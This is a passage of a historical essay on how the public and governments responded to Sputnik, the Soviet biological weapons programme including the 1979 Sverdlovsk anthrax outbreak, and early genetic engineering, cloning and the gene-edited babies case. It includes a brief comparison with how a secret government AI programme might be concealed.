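Eisenhower tried to calm the country. At a press conference on 9 October he said that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". He had good reason to be calm, because photographs from the U-2, a secret spy plane, had shown him that the Soviets were not far ahead in missiles. In November Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but he refused. His critics, who had not seen this evidence, took his calm for complacency.

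Secrecy made his position worse in other ways. The administration had told Americans little about their own missiles. Clifford Furnas, a former assistant secretary of defense, later testified to a House subcommittee that people would have had more confidence if they had known more. On 21 October the magazine *Aviation Week* revealed that American radar stations in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile tests for two years. Wilkinson's *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* describes the magazine's editor as furious that the government had kept quiet about the tests. Within weeks of the launch, the Defense Department began to release some results of missile tests.

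Sputnik served aims that many politicians and officers already had. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who had argued for years that the Soviets were getting ahead in missiles, demanded a special session of Congress, a single head for the missile programme and more money for defence. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, mocked the promise of a better American satellite, suggesting it might have chrome trim. Representative William Minshall, a Republican, accused the CIA of being asleep. He had probably not been told about its estimates, which only a few senior members of Congress had heard. Prior knowledge did not stop Senator Richard Russell from raising the alarm. He said that the CIA had kept those senior members fully informed, but he still declared that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapons".

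The armed services were competing for missile money. General Thomas Power, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers, warned that the Soviets would attack once they had enough missiles. The Army asked again to launch a satellite with the rocket Eisenhower had passed over, and put Explorer 1 into orbit on 31 January 1958.

### What the polls showed

The public was calmer than this suggests. In October 1958 two social psychologists, Donald Michael and Raymond Bauer, spoke about American reactions to crises at a seminar in Washington. The record, the International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), includes these results:

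| Poll | Result |
|---|---|
| Gallup | About half were surprised by the satellite |
| Gallup, in Washington and Chicago | 50% saw a blow to American prestige |
| Gallup | 60% expected the United States to make the next great advance |
| Opinion Research Corporation | 13% thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36% that it was behind but would catch up, and 46% that it was at least level |
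| *Minneapolis Star and Tribune*, in Minnesota | 65% thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days |

According to the seminar record, any trauma was in Washington, not among the general public. Politicians had judged the public mood by the amount of news coverage, and their statements then led to more coverage. Some of the surveys were local, and the confidence they recorded came partly from ignorance. In a Baltimore survey, only about 17 percent of respondents had a realistic idea of what a satellite was. But the results are consistent, and they are better evidence of public feeling than headlines are.

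Historians have moved towards the view that American alarm over Sputnik grew gradually. NASA's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* gives the older account, in which the launch had a "Pearl Harbor" effect on public opinion. Michael Neufeld, a space historian at the Smithsonian Institution whom Bunk cites, says that many Americans at first admired the achievement and cared more about the fight over school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas. Concern grew in November, when the Soviets orbited a much heavier satellite carrying a dog, and again on 6 December, when the first Vanguard rocket carrying a satellite exploded on live television.

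Most likely, editors, politicians and officers started the alarm, and later events spread it. The fear had some basis, since a rocket able to launch a satellite did bring an ICBM closer. Experts had known this for years, but it became a political crisis only when there was an event that everyone could hear and people had demands already prepared.

### Money and new agencies

In the first week the government changed almost nothing. The National Security Council met on 10 October, and Eisenhower told it to keep to the existing satellite plan.

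Larger measures followed within a year. On 22 January 1958 Eisenhower gave certain missile and space programmes the highest national priority, according to the State Department's *Briefing Note for May 13 NSC Meeting*. These included the Atlas and Titan ICBMs, the submarine-launched Polaris missile and missile defence research. In February Congress voted about $1.3 billion in extra defence money, and the Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which at first ran most of the military space projects.

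Eisenhower signed the law creating the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) on 29 July 1958, and the agency opened on 1 October. It took over an older aviation research agency with about 8,000 employees and an annual budget of about $100 million. By the mid-1960s, as it prepared to land astronauts on the Moon, NASA was spending more than $5 billion a year.

The National Defense Education Act of 2 September 1958 provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Its main sponsors, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott of Alabama, had wanted federal aid to education long before Sputnik, and after the launch they could present it as a matter of defence.

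By comparison, the planners of 1955, who already knew what was at stake, had asked for about $20 million for a satellite. The new laws were binding, but they mainly provided money and set up institutions, and they restrained nobody. In July 1958 the United States also signed an agreement to resume sharing nuclear weapons information with Britain, which it had stopped doing in 1946. Almost all of these measures were meant to help the country catch up with or overtake the Soviet Union.

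The Soviet leaders began to exploit the success of Sputnik only when they saw the uproar in the West. Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, recalled that he congratulated the engineers and went calmly to bed. *Pravda* did not make the launch its main story the next morning. On 17 October the US Information Agency, which studied opinion abroad, concluded that near-hysteria in the United States was adding to the worry in friendly countries, according to a summary published by NASA.

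### The missile gap

The longest-lasting fear was of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in ICBMs that would allow a surprise attack on American bomber bases. In 1957 and 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 ICBMs by the early 1960s. That was how many Soviet factories could produce if the government gave missiles priority, but critics treated it as a forecast. John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap in his 1960 presidential campaign, as Spiked's *Sputnik* (2007) recounts.

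The Soviets had decided not to build many R-7s, which were cumbersome and slow to prepare. The U-2 had photographed too little of the country to prove this. Satellites photographed much more of it from August 1960, and in September 1961 a new estimate put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 10 to 25. The true number was about four, while the United States had several dozen.

The Soviets did have a lead in 1957, but it was narrower than people feared. That December, science adviser James Killian told Eisenhower that the United States was probably behind because it had started much later, and that its technology was not inferior. People wrongly inferred a large Soviet force from a few successful launches. Soviet secrecy about the number of missiles and Khrushchev's boasts encouraged this mistake. By the time the error was clear, the United States was building hundreds of missiles.

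### From a boycotted committee to a treaty

Early attempts to keep weapons out of space failed, as efforts at nuclear control had in 1946, because each side asked the other to give up an advantage. In January 1958 Eisenhower proposed that space be used only for peaceful purposes, which would have banned tests of missiles that flew through it. The Soviets, who seemed to be ahead in such missiles, answered in March that the United States must also close its military bases abroad.

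In December 1958 the United Nations General Assembly set up a temporary committee of 18 countries on the peaceful uses of outer space. The Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia boycotted it because Western countries and their allies had most of the seats. In December 1959 the Assembly made the committee permanent and enlarged it to 24 members. That month, the US National Security Council's *NSC 5918 US Policy on Outer Space* still described space as an area of "intense competition". Disputes kept the permanent committee from meeting until November 1961.

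The Soviet position changed after the test ban treaty of August 1963. In September Andrei Gromyko, by then the Soviet foreign minister, told the General Assembly that his government was ready to ban nuclear weapons from orbit without settling the other disputes. The United States said it had no plans to put them there, and in October the Assembly unanimously called on all states to refrain from doing so. The two powers proposed treaty texts in 1966, and the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967. The US Senate approved it by 88 votes to 0, and it took effect that October.

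This agreement was easier to reach than one on atomic bombs because neither country had nuclear weapons in orbit to destroy, and neither gave up much by promising not to put them there. NSC 5520 had pointed out in 1955 that an object released from a satellite stays in orbit beside the satellite instead of falling on the country below. A missile on the ground was cheaper, more accurate and easier to control than a weapon in orbit.

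Both governments also wanted their satellites to cross other countries freely. The Americans had hoped since 1955 that a scientific satellite would establish the right to do so and prepare the way for spy satellites. Sputnik established that right for them, because it flew over much of the world and no government protested. By 1963 the Soviets had spy satellites too, and they stopped demanding a ban on America's.

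Checking compliance was also less of an obstacle. Radar could detect launches from far away, so the treaty did not require inspectors to visit factories or launch sites. Radar could not show whether a satellite carried a bomb, but a country that cheated would have gained little.

The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, forbids any country to claim the Moon or any other celestial body, and bans military bases and weapons tests there. It permits spy satellites, and it does not apply to ICBMs, which pass through space without going into orbit. In November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviets seemed to be testing a weapon that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit. He said this did not violate the treaty.

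## The Soviet biological weapons programme, 1973 to 1992

Outsiders can detect a rocket launch from far away, but not germs growing inside a closed building. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling disease agents as weapons. It then ran a biological weapons programme that the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls by far the largest of any nation, and hid the programme's scale from Western governments until 1989. No historical case is stronger evidence that large, dangerous programmes can be hidden.

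### A treaty without inspectors

President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the country destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain proposed a treaty banning such weapons, with inspections in its draft, but American and Soviet negotiators took the inspections out, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The convention took effect in March 1975 without inspectors. At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of Soviet work on biological weapons.

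The Soviet programme began in 1928 and was stagnating by the late 1960s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives much of the credit for reviving it to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the country's leaders. He feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind and argued that genetic engineering could produce deadlier and hardier microbes. He reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Several former weapons scientists thought he mainly wanted influence and research money.

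### Behind civilian medicine

A secret decree of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that grew from the mid-1970s under the pretence that all its work was civilian. Another decree, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, which provided a civilian explanation for new laboratories. Much of the cover story was true, since by 1988 Biopreparat controlled the country's production of vaccines. Soviet military institutes had also long worked on both weapons and protection against disease. Scientists at one of them developed an anthrax vaccine for livestock, and the number of farm animals dying of anthrax fell from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500 in 1960.

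Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in the whole weapons programme, divided among Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Other accounts put at least 40 in Biopreparat alone by 1988. The counts probably differ because some include plants that mostly made ordinary medicines. Between 1,000 and 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly pathogens, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Seven or eight factories stood ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war.

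These laboratories looked innocent because their equipment was dual-use, meaning it could serve peaceful or military ends. Vaccine plants and weapons plants both grow bacteria in large tanks. Scientists who test vaccines also need the live pathogen and animals to infect with it. The convention allows such work for protective and other peaceful purposes, so whether a laboratory is legal depends on how much it makes and what its owners intend, neither of which an outsider can see from the street.

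Even a detailed description of an experiment may not reveal its purpose. Soviet and later Russian scientists made an anthrax vaccine strain resistant to several antibiotics, with the stated aim of letting doctors give patients the vaccine and antibiotics together. They also added genes from a related bacterium to the same strain, ostensibly to study how anthrax affects the immune system. The altered strain could overcome the standard vaccine in animals, as Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*.

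Few insiders could have described the whole programme. Zilinskas writes that it had a higher classification than nuclear weapons, because the convention was about to make it illegal, and that even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance for high-level decisions. Between 1990 and 1993 researchers interviewed former senior Soviet planners about military strategy, and the two volumes they produced do not contain the word "biological". The programme's scientists had to attend briefings at which the KGB, the secret police, told them that the United States was doing the same work.

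### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. People involved in the programme said maintenance workers had failed to replace a vent filter (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). People downwind began to fall ill two days after the release.

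Soviet doctors later reported 64 deaths, while a government list of victims, drawn up from KGB records to compensate their families, has 68 names. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, removed three people from the list whose tissue samples did not support the diagnosis and added an unidentified man, for a total of 66. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses who spoke of about 105 deaths and an article that gave as many as a thousand. The KGB had removed the hospital records, so nobody can be certain of the number. But Meselson's team checked the official list against gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews, and thought it might include most or all of the dead.

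The authorities falsely blamed contaminated meat. This was believable because anthrax had long occurred among livestock in the region, and animals south of the city really were dying of it. The public health campaign also made the explanation look true, as posters warned people about uninspected meat and officials burned meat from the south at road checkpoints.

In October 1979 a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt briefly reported a germ accident, but the CIA thought the evidence insufficient. After more detailed stories appeared early in 1980, American analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from the previous spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. Until then, nobody had known what to look for. By March the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency thought that "the evidence points strongly to an illegal store of biological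 agents". The State Department asked for confidential talks between experts. The Soviet government denied everything and kept foreigners out of the city.

American experts disagreed about what had happened. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to examine its evidence, and he was sceptical. New cases had appeared for about six weeks, which was hard to explain because experts believed that inhaled anthrax made people ill within days. The analysts therefore supposed that the first victims had breathed in spores and that later ones had eaten infected beef. Meselson pointed out that there was no evidence of intestinal anthrax, which this theory required. That made him doubt the agency's informants, most of whom were passing on what Soviet doctors had said. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing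 unusual.

The agencies were less credible because they had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that turned out to be unsubstantiated. In April 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present the meat explanation at meetings in the United States, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

He changed his mind after Russia let him and his colleagues into the city in 1992 and 1993. They worked out where 66 of the patients, including some survivors, had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty had been in a narrow strip that ran south from Compound 19 for about 4 kilometres. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction for most of 2 April and very rarely during the rest of the month. Five patients who lived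 and worked elsewhere had attended a military reserve course that began on 2 April inside the strip.

Contaminated meat would not have made people ill along a line that followed the wind. Inhaled spores also explained the late deaths, because old experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks. The intelligence agencies had been right about the source of the outbreak but wrong that the later victims had caught anthrax from meat. The CIA had also described the medical response as almost entirely military, when in fact soldiers had taken little part in it.

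The amount of anthrax released is still disputed. The amount matters because vaccine research, which the convention allows, could explain a small release but hardly a large one. Meselson and colleagues estimated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. They worked backwards from the death rate at a pipe workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind, where about 2 percent of the workers had died. If a dose of 8,000 spores kills half of the people who inhale it, and some people are much more vulnerable than others, a dose of nine spores is enough to kill 2 percent. Compound 19 would then have released about 4 billion spores. On other assumptions, including that everyone is equally vulnerable, the figure is 150 times larger.

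The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated as much as 10 kilograms, and a veteran of the American weapons programme said that he and other experts "hooted" at the lower figure. People who had worked in the Soviet programme said the site produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and their evidence is probably a better guide to its purpose than either estimate. In 1998 a Russian general was still denying that an accident at the site had caused the outbreak.

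Western accusations about one site did not stop the programme. The Soviet Union reacted to the accident by moving its anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, an isolated city in Kazakhstan, where a new plant could make an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days.

### What the defectors revealed

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, became the programme's first defector when he went over to Britain. Zilinskas dates the defection to March, but Leitenberg and Hoffman (2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*) both date it to October. Pasechnik told the British how large Biopreparat was, and they told the Americans. He also said that its scientists were developing genetically engineered pathogens. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he showed that the Soviet effort was ten times larger than British or American intelligence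 had estimated.

Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, defected in 1992 after serving as Biopreparat's deputy director. The public learned much of what he knew only when he testified to Congress in 1998 and published a book in 1999.

The full scale of the programme stayed secret, although Western services had strongly suspected its existence for years and were mostly right. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency published a report arguing that the Soviet effort was far too large for peaceful purposes. But dozens of institutes and plants were preparing for a major war, which is a much larger matter than an illegal store of anthrax at a military site. Wampler and Blanton conclude that the American accusations of the 1980s, which sounded extreme to many people at the time, had understated the problem.

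Suspicion is also a poor substitute for knowledge because governments suspect innocent rivals. A government that suspects all its rivals will sometimes be right without having discovered their secrets. In 1972 the Soviet health minister visited American weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. American agencies had made matters worse by using a double agent to tell the Soviets, falsely, that the United States was continuing a covert programme. Leitenberg doubts that this deception influenced the Soviet decision to cheat. Soviet intelligence never found the fictitious programme, but it could not easily have proved that there wasn't one.

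Concealment times for this case therefore depend on what each group learned, as well as when:

| Group | What it learned | When | Time since the decision of late 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American intelligence | Strong signs of an illegal anthrax store | March 1980 | About 8 years |
| British and American governments | The approximate scale of the programme | Late 1989 | About 18 years |
| The public | Russia's admission that the programme existed | Spring 1992 | About 20 years |

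Each period is about three years shorter if counted from 1975, when the convention took effect. Either way, nobody outside the Soviet Union learned the programme's scale in time to stop the country from building it.

### Why Britain and the United States kept quiet

Once the British and American governments had good evidence, they said little about it in public. President George H. W. Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989 and did not raise the matter. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow privately delivered a formal protest. Leitenberg dates the protest to mid-March, but the Soviet papers that Hoffman obtained support the May date, because they show that Lev Zaikov, a senior official, wrote to Gorbachev about it on 15 May.

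A few days after the protest, the American secretary of state, James Baker, handed a paper on the programme to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in the back of a limousine, with only their two interpreters present. Bush spoke to Gorbachev privately in June. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which British and American leaders and officials pressed the Soviets to close the programme.

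Soviet leaders continued to deny that the programme existed. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said, and the ministry gave way. In August Shevardnadze told Baker, from talking points that officials had prepared, "We have no biological weapons." According to Leitenberg, Gorbachev knew this was false, although his own officials had also lied to him about the programme.

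In January 1991, after long negotiations, British and American experts visited parts of the complex for the first time. They could walk through the buildings and had a defector's account to guide them. The Soviets still admitted nothing, but the experts left even more suspicious that a massive weapons programme existed.

The West probably stayed silent mainly because it needed Gorbachev. The Berlin Wall fell about two weeks after Pasechnik defected, and the future of Germany was undecided. Gorbachev was losing power at home, and a public scandal might have helped his hard-line opponents. Protecting Pasechnik is a less convincing reason, because Soviet officials knew he had gone and were already preparing for questions. A private protest also gave Gorbachev a chance to close the programme without humiliation. But it put him under less pressure, and citizens of all three countries could not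 judge whether their leaders were handling the matter well.

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration had publicly accused the Soviet Union on much weaker evidence. Relations were already bad, so the administration had less to lose. How much Western governments said seems to have depended more on what they wanted from Moscow than on what they knew. In August 1990, while British and American leaders were still raising the programme in private, a Soviet newspaper, *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, blamed the Sverdlovsk outbreak on the military.

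### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral statement

The official denials ended, for a time, after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak. In February 1992 he told Bush that the American accusations were true. In April he issued a decree promising that Russia would obey the convention, and in May a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible for the outbreak.

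Yeltsin had promised to abolish the programme and dismiss the officials who ran it, but they kept their posts. After further defections, Britain and the United States said the work was continuing. In September 1992 they got Russia to sign a trilateral statement agreeing to let visitors into the Defence Ministry's biological facilities. Russian negotiators stalled from 1993 until the talks ended in 1996. According to Leitenberg, Yeltsin had long since lost interest, despite repeated appeals from President Bill Clinton.

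Western funding opened more sites to outsiders than the statement did. The United States and the European Union paid to convert the Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry sites to civilian work, and in return they could see what happened there. Newly independent Kazakhstan let an American team into Stepnogorsk in 1995. But three Defence Ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, and the concealment there may be continuing. Leitenberg writes that nobody outside knows whether or when the weapons work stopped.

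The international reaction was weak for a programme of this size. The convention did not gain inspectors. In 2022, fifty years after countries signed it, a review conference set up a working group to consider verification and other ways to strengthen it (Dando and Whitby, 2024).

### How an AI programme would compare

Biopreparat's best protection was that its peaceful and dangerous work looked alike, and the same would be true of a secret AI programme. A government could place such a programme inside a company with real customers, and most of the staff would not need to know its full purpose. A rival's intelligence service might suspect the truth for years without proving it. If it did find proof, its government might stay silent to protect a negotiation or an alliance.

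An AI programme might be harder to hide than the Soviet biological weapons programme was. An ordinary vaccine plant has room for biological weapons work but not for the hardware for a frontier model. Employees of an American AI company can resign and call a journalist, whereas Soviet scientists lived in a police state and, for most of the period, had no free press to talk to. The Soviet Union could also keep its weapons in reserve without revealing anything, but an AI system is of little value until somebody runs it, and running it against outsiders may leave evidence.

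The Soviet Union had to keep its programme secret for as long as it wanted the weapons, which turned out to be two decades. An AI project might need secrecy for only a few months, which a much less disciplined organisation could manage.

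## Genetic engineering, cloning and gene-edited babies, 1973 to 2021

The Soviet weapons scientists hoped to use genetic engineering, which biologists in the United States had only just invented. Those biologists were open about it, and in 1974 they warned the public that it might be dangerous and asked colleagues everywhere to stop some of the experiments. But scientists kept two later breakthroughs quiet for a time: Dolly, a cloned sheep born in Scotland in 1996, and the gene-edited babies that He Jiankui announced in China in 2018. Governments responded to all three mainly with restraint, whereas they had responded to the bomb and Sputnik by trying to get ahead.

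### The scientists who raised the alarm

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was making some that contained genes from a tumour virus. Robert Pollack, a biologist at another laboratory, worried that it might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and the human gut. Berg had not planned to put it into bacteria, but he could not be certain his staff were safe, so he stopped, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

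In January 1973 Berg held a first meeting on laboratory hazards at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Some of the scientists there already saw drawbacks to taking precautions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale as saying that precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer, and that scientists should accept some risk.

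By that summer Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. They used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. Scientists at a conference on nucleic acids heard about the work and asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. They also made their concern public in the journal *Science* the same year. The academy asked Berg for advice.

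In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that such bacteria did not already carry. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself. They asked only for caution about putting DNA from animals themselves into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most American medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were judging a potential risk and had little data.

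Cohen and Boyer were among the eleven who signed, so the people best able to do the experiments were giving up work of their own. Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal to the physicists' 1939 attempt to stop publishing on fission. Unlike the physicists, who had wanted to keep working and hide their results, the biologists stopped the work and published their fears.

The National Library of Medicine describes the pause as universally observed, but this can only be known for scientists who worked openly, since nobody could check whether the Soviet weapons laboratories had paused too.

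The better-known Asilomar meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975, according to Imperiale and Casadevall's *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025). 134 scientists attended according to *Time*, or 150 according to the National Library of Medicine, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The participants agreed, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict rules. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the main principle was to match precautions to each experiment's estimated risk as closely as possible.

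The NIH turned this principle into guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines assigned every type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good practice, P3 required a laboratory kept at low air pressure so that air would flow in and not out, and P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving. The guidelines also set a level of biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. At the middle level, EK2, only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside. At the highest, EK3, scientists had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

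Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did not want to leave regulation of the research to the NIH. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, and in July 1976 the city council called for a three-month halt to all work at P3 and P4. It later extended the halt and asked a board of local residents to study the question. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that let the research proceed under the federal guidelines with some extra safeguards. Congress passed none of the federal proposals of the 1970s. The National Library of Medicine states that no state or local proposals became law either, but the Cambridge ordinance did.

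The NIH could enforce its guidelines without a law because it funded the great majority of the projects and could withdraw the money. It could also change the guidelines easily. Within a few years, experience with engineered bacteria suggested that the danger was minimal, as many scientists had expected. The NIH issued looser guidelines in December 1978, which *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* says proposed shifting the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* reports that into the early 1980s the NIH handed more of the reviewing to others and exempted whole types of experiment.

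### Dolly, 1996 and 1997

Dolly was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Ian Wilmut and his colleagues at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, took cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe and fused them with unfertilised eggs from which they had removed the genetic material. Griffin, who was the institute's assistant director, writes in *Dolly* that the team made 277 of these eggs, that 29 grew well enough to implant in surrogate mothers, and that one lamb was born alive, on 5 July 1996.

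The team told the public nothing for more than seven months, mostly for ordinary academic reasons. The experiments took a few more weeks, and writing the paper and getting it accepted by the journal *Nature* took several months. Leading journals expected authors to stay silent until publication. Varsity's *This week in scientific history* (2019) says the institute was also waiting to submit a patent application. Publicizing an invention before applying can prevent the inventor from getting a patent.

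Roslin's project was not secret. It had produced two lambs, Megan and Morag, from cultured embryo cells in 1995. Outsiders did not know that the method also worked with adult cells, which most biologists thought impossible, so a rival could have known exactly what Roslin was working on and still have been astonished by the result.

*Nature* planned to publish the paper on 27 February 1997 and sent an advance notice to journalists, who had agreed not to use it until the evening before. Late on Saturday 22 February, two callers warned the institute that the *Observer*, a British Sunday newspaper, would run the story the next day. According to *British journalism's greatest ever scoops* (Wilson, 2012), the newspaper's science writer, Robin McKie, had received a tip and at first did not believe it. The University of Edinburgh's *The Life of Dolly* says that the Roslin team chose to announce Dolly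 then, to coincide with the paper. Griffin describes a leak, and his account is more convincing. The leak came only four days before the planned date, after the scientists had kept the secret for nearly eight months.

The *Observer* story, *Scientists clone adult sheep* (McKie, 1997), told readers at once that the technique could be used on humans and that this would be illegal in Britain. Roslin and its partners answered more than 2,000 telephone calls in a week. Griffin concluded that the public was much calmer than the press, because the institute received rather few letters. The number of letters to one institute is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the polls taken after Sputnik.

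President Bill Clinton asked his bioethics commission to report within 90 days. Without waiting for the report, he barred federal funding for cloning human beings on 4 March, nine days after the *Observer* story. He could act this quickly because no federally funded scientist was known to be cloning people. The order did not apply to private funding, and Congress never passed a nationwide ban.

International bodies were also quick at first. On 11 November 1997 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding declaration on the human genome that called reproductive cloning (cloning to produce a child) contrary to human dignity. The Council of Europe went further with a protocol that prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another. It opened for signature in January 1998 and came into force in March 2001, but only for the countries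 that ratified it. Britain, where Dolly was born, did not sign it.

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning at the United Nations. It seemed achievable, since hardly any government defended cloning babies. But scientists also hoped to clone human embryos for medical research, and the United States and many Catholic countries wanted to ban that as well. Britain, Belgium and others refused. A treaty against reproductive cloning alone might have passed, but its opponents feared that it would imply approval of the research. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Governments agreed that cloning babies was dangerous but produced no treaty against it, because they tied it to the dispute over research.

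Griffin thought a megalomaniac was unlikely to be the first to misuse cloning. He expected fertility clinics in the United States or the Far East to test the ethical limits. Two decades later, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, tested them with gene editing.

### The people who knew about the gene-edited babies

CRISPR, which dates from 2012, is a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. If a scientist uses it on an embryo that becomes a child, the child's descendants can inherit the change. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology, wanted to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. He recruited eight couples in which the husband had HIV.

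There was little medical reason to edit the embryos, since washing the sperm already prevents a father with HIV from infecting his child. At a small meeting in Berkeley, California, in January 2017, He Jiankui said that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he asked a hospital ethics committee for permission to do so. He showed participants the consent forms that June.

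Sixty people outside the study knew or suspected what was going on, according to a list by Ryan Ferrell, the publicist He Jiankui had hired. Cohen (2019), in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, reports the list and describes many of the people on it. Ferrell had an interest in showing that his client had not acted alone, but interviews and emails support much of what Cohen tells. These are some of the better-documented cases:

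| Insider | What he learned | How he responded |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Deem, Rice University, He Jiankui's former doctoral adviser | Attended a meeting where couples gave their consent | Worked with him and defended the research |
| Stephen Quake, Stanford | The plan, early on, and the pregnancy in April 2018 | Says he discouraged it and urged proper approval; congratulated him on the pregnancy |
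| Craig Mello, University of Massachusetts, a Nobel laureate | The pregnancy in April 2018 | Objected, and asked not to hear any more |
| Matthew Porteus, Stanford | That an ethics committee had approved the plan, early in 2018 | Told him angrily that it was wrong |
| William Hurlbut, Stanford, a bioethicist | The plan; later suspected an attempt at pregnancy | Spent many hours trying to dissuade him |
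| Pei Duanqing, Guangzhou, a stem cell scientist | The implanted embryos, a few months before the news, according to two unnamed sources | Criticised it strongly |

It is unclear how much Chinese officials knew. The university, the national health commission and the Chinese Academy of Sciences all said they had not known. But in a text message, He Jiankui wrote that he had discussed the timing of the announcement with a "Mayor Xie". Two people close to him identified Xie as a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district, who did not answer Cohen's emails. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, concluded that China's government must have known everything, on the grounds that it has the best surveillance in the world. This is a poor argument, because a government that can watch a scientist may not be watching him, or may not understand what it sees. The text message is better evidence, but only of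 what one local official may have heard.

### Why they kept quiet

Several insiders thought they had talked He Jiankui out of the plan or did not know how far he had gone. Porteus heard nothing more after their meeting and assumed the trial would not go ahead, but it was already under way, and the team had tried once to start a pregnancy. "In retrospect, I could have raised a hue and cry", Porteus says in Associated Press' *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018). Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, also found that those who had spoken to He defended their silence by saying they had been unsure of his intentions.

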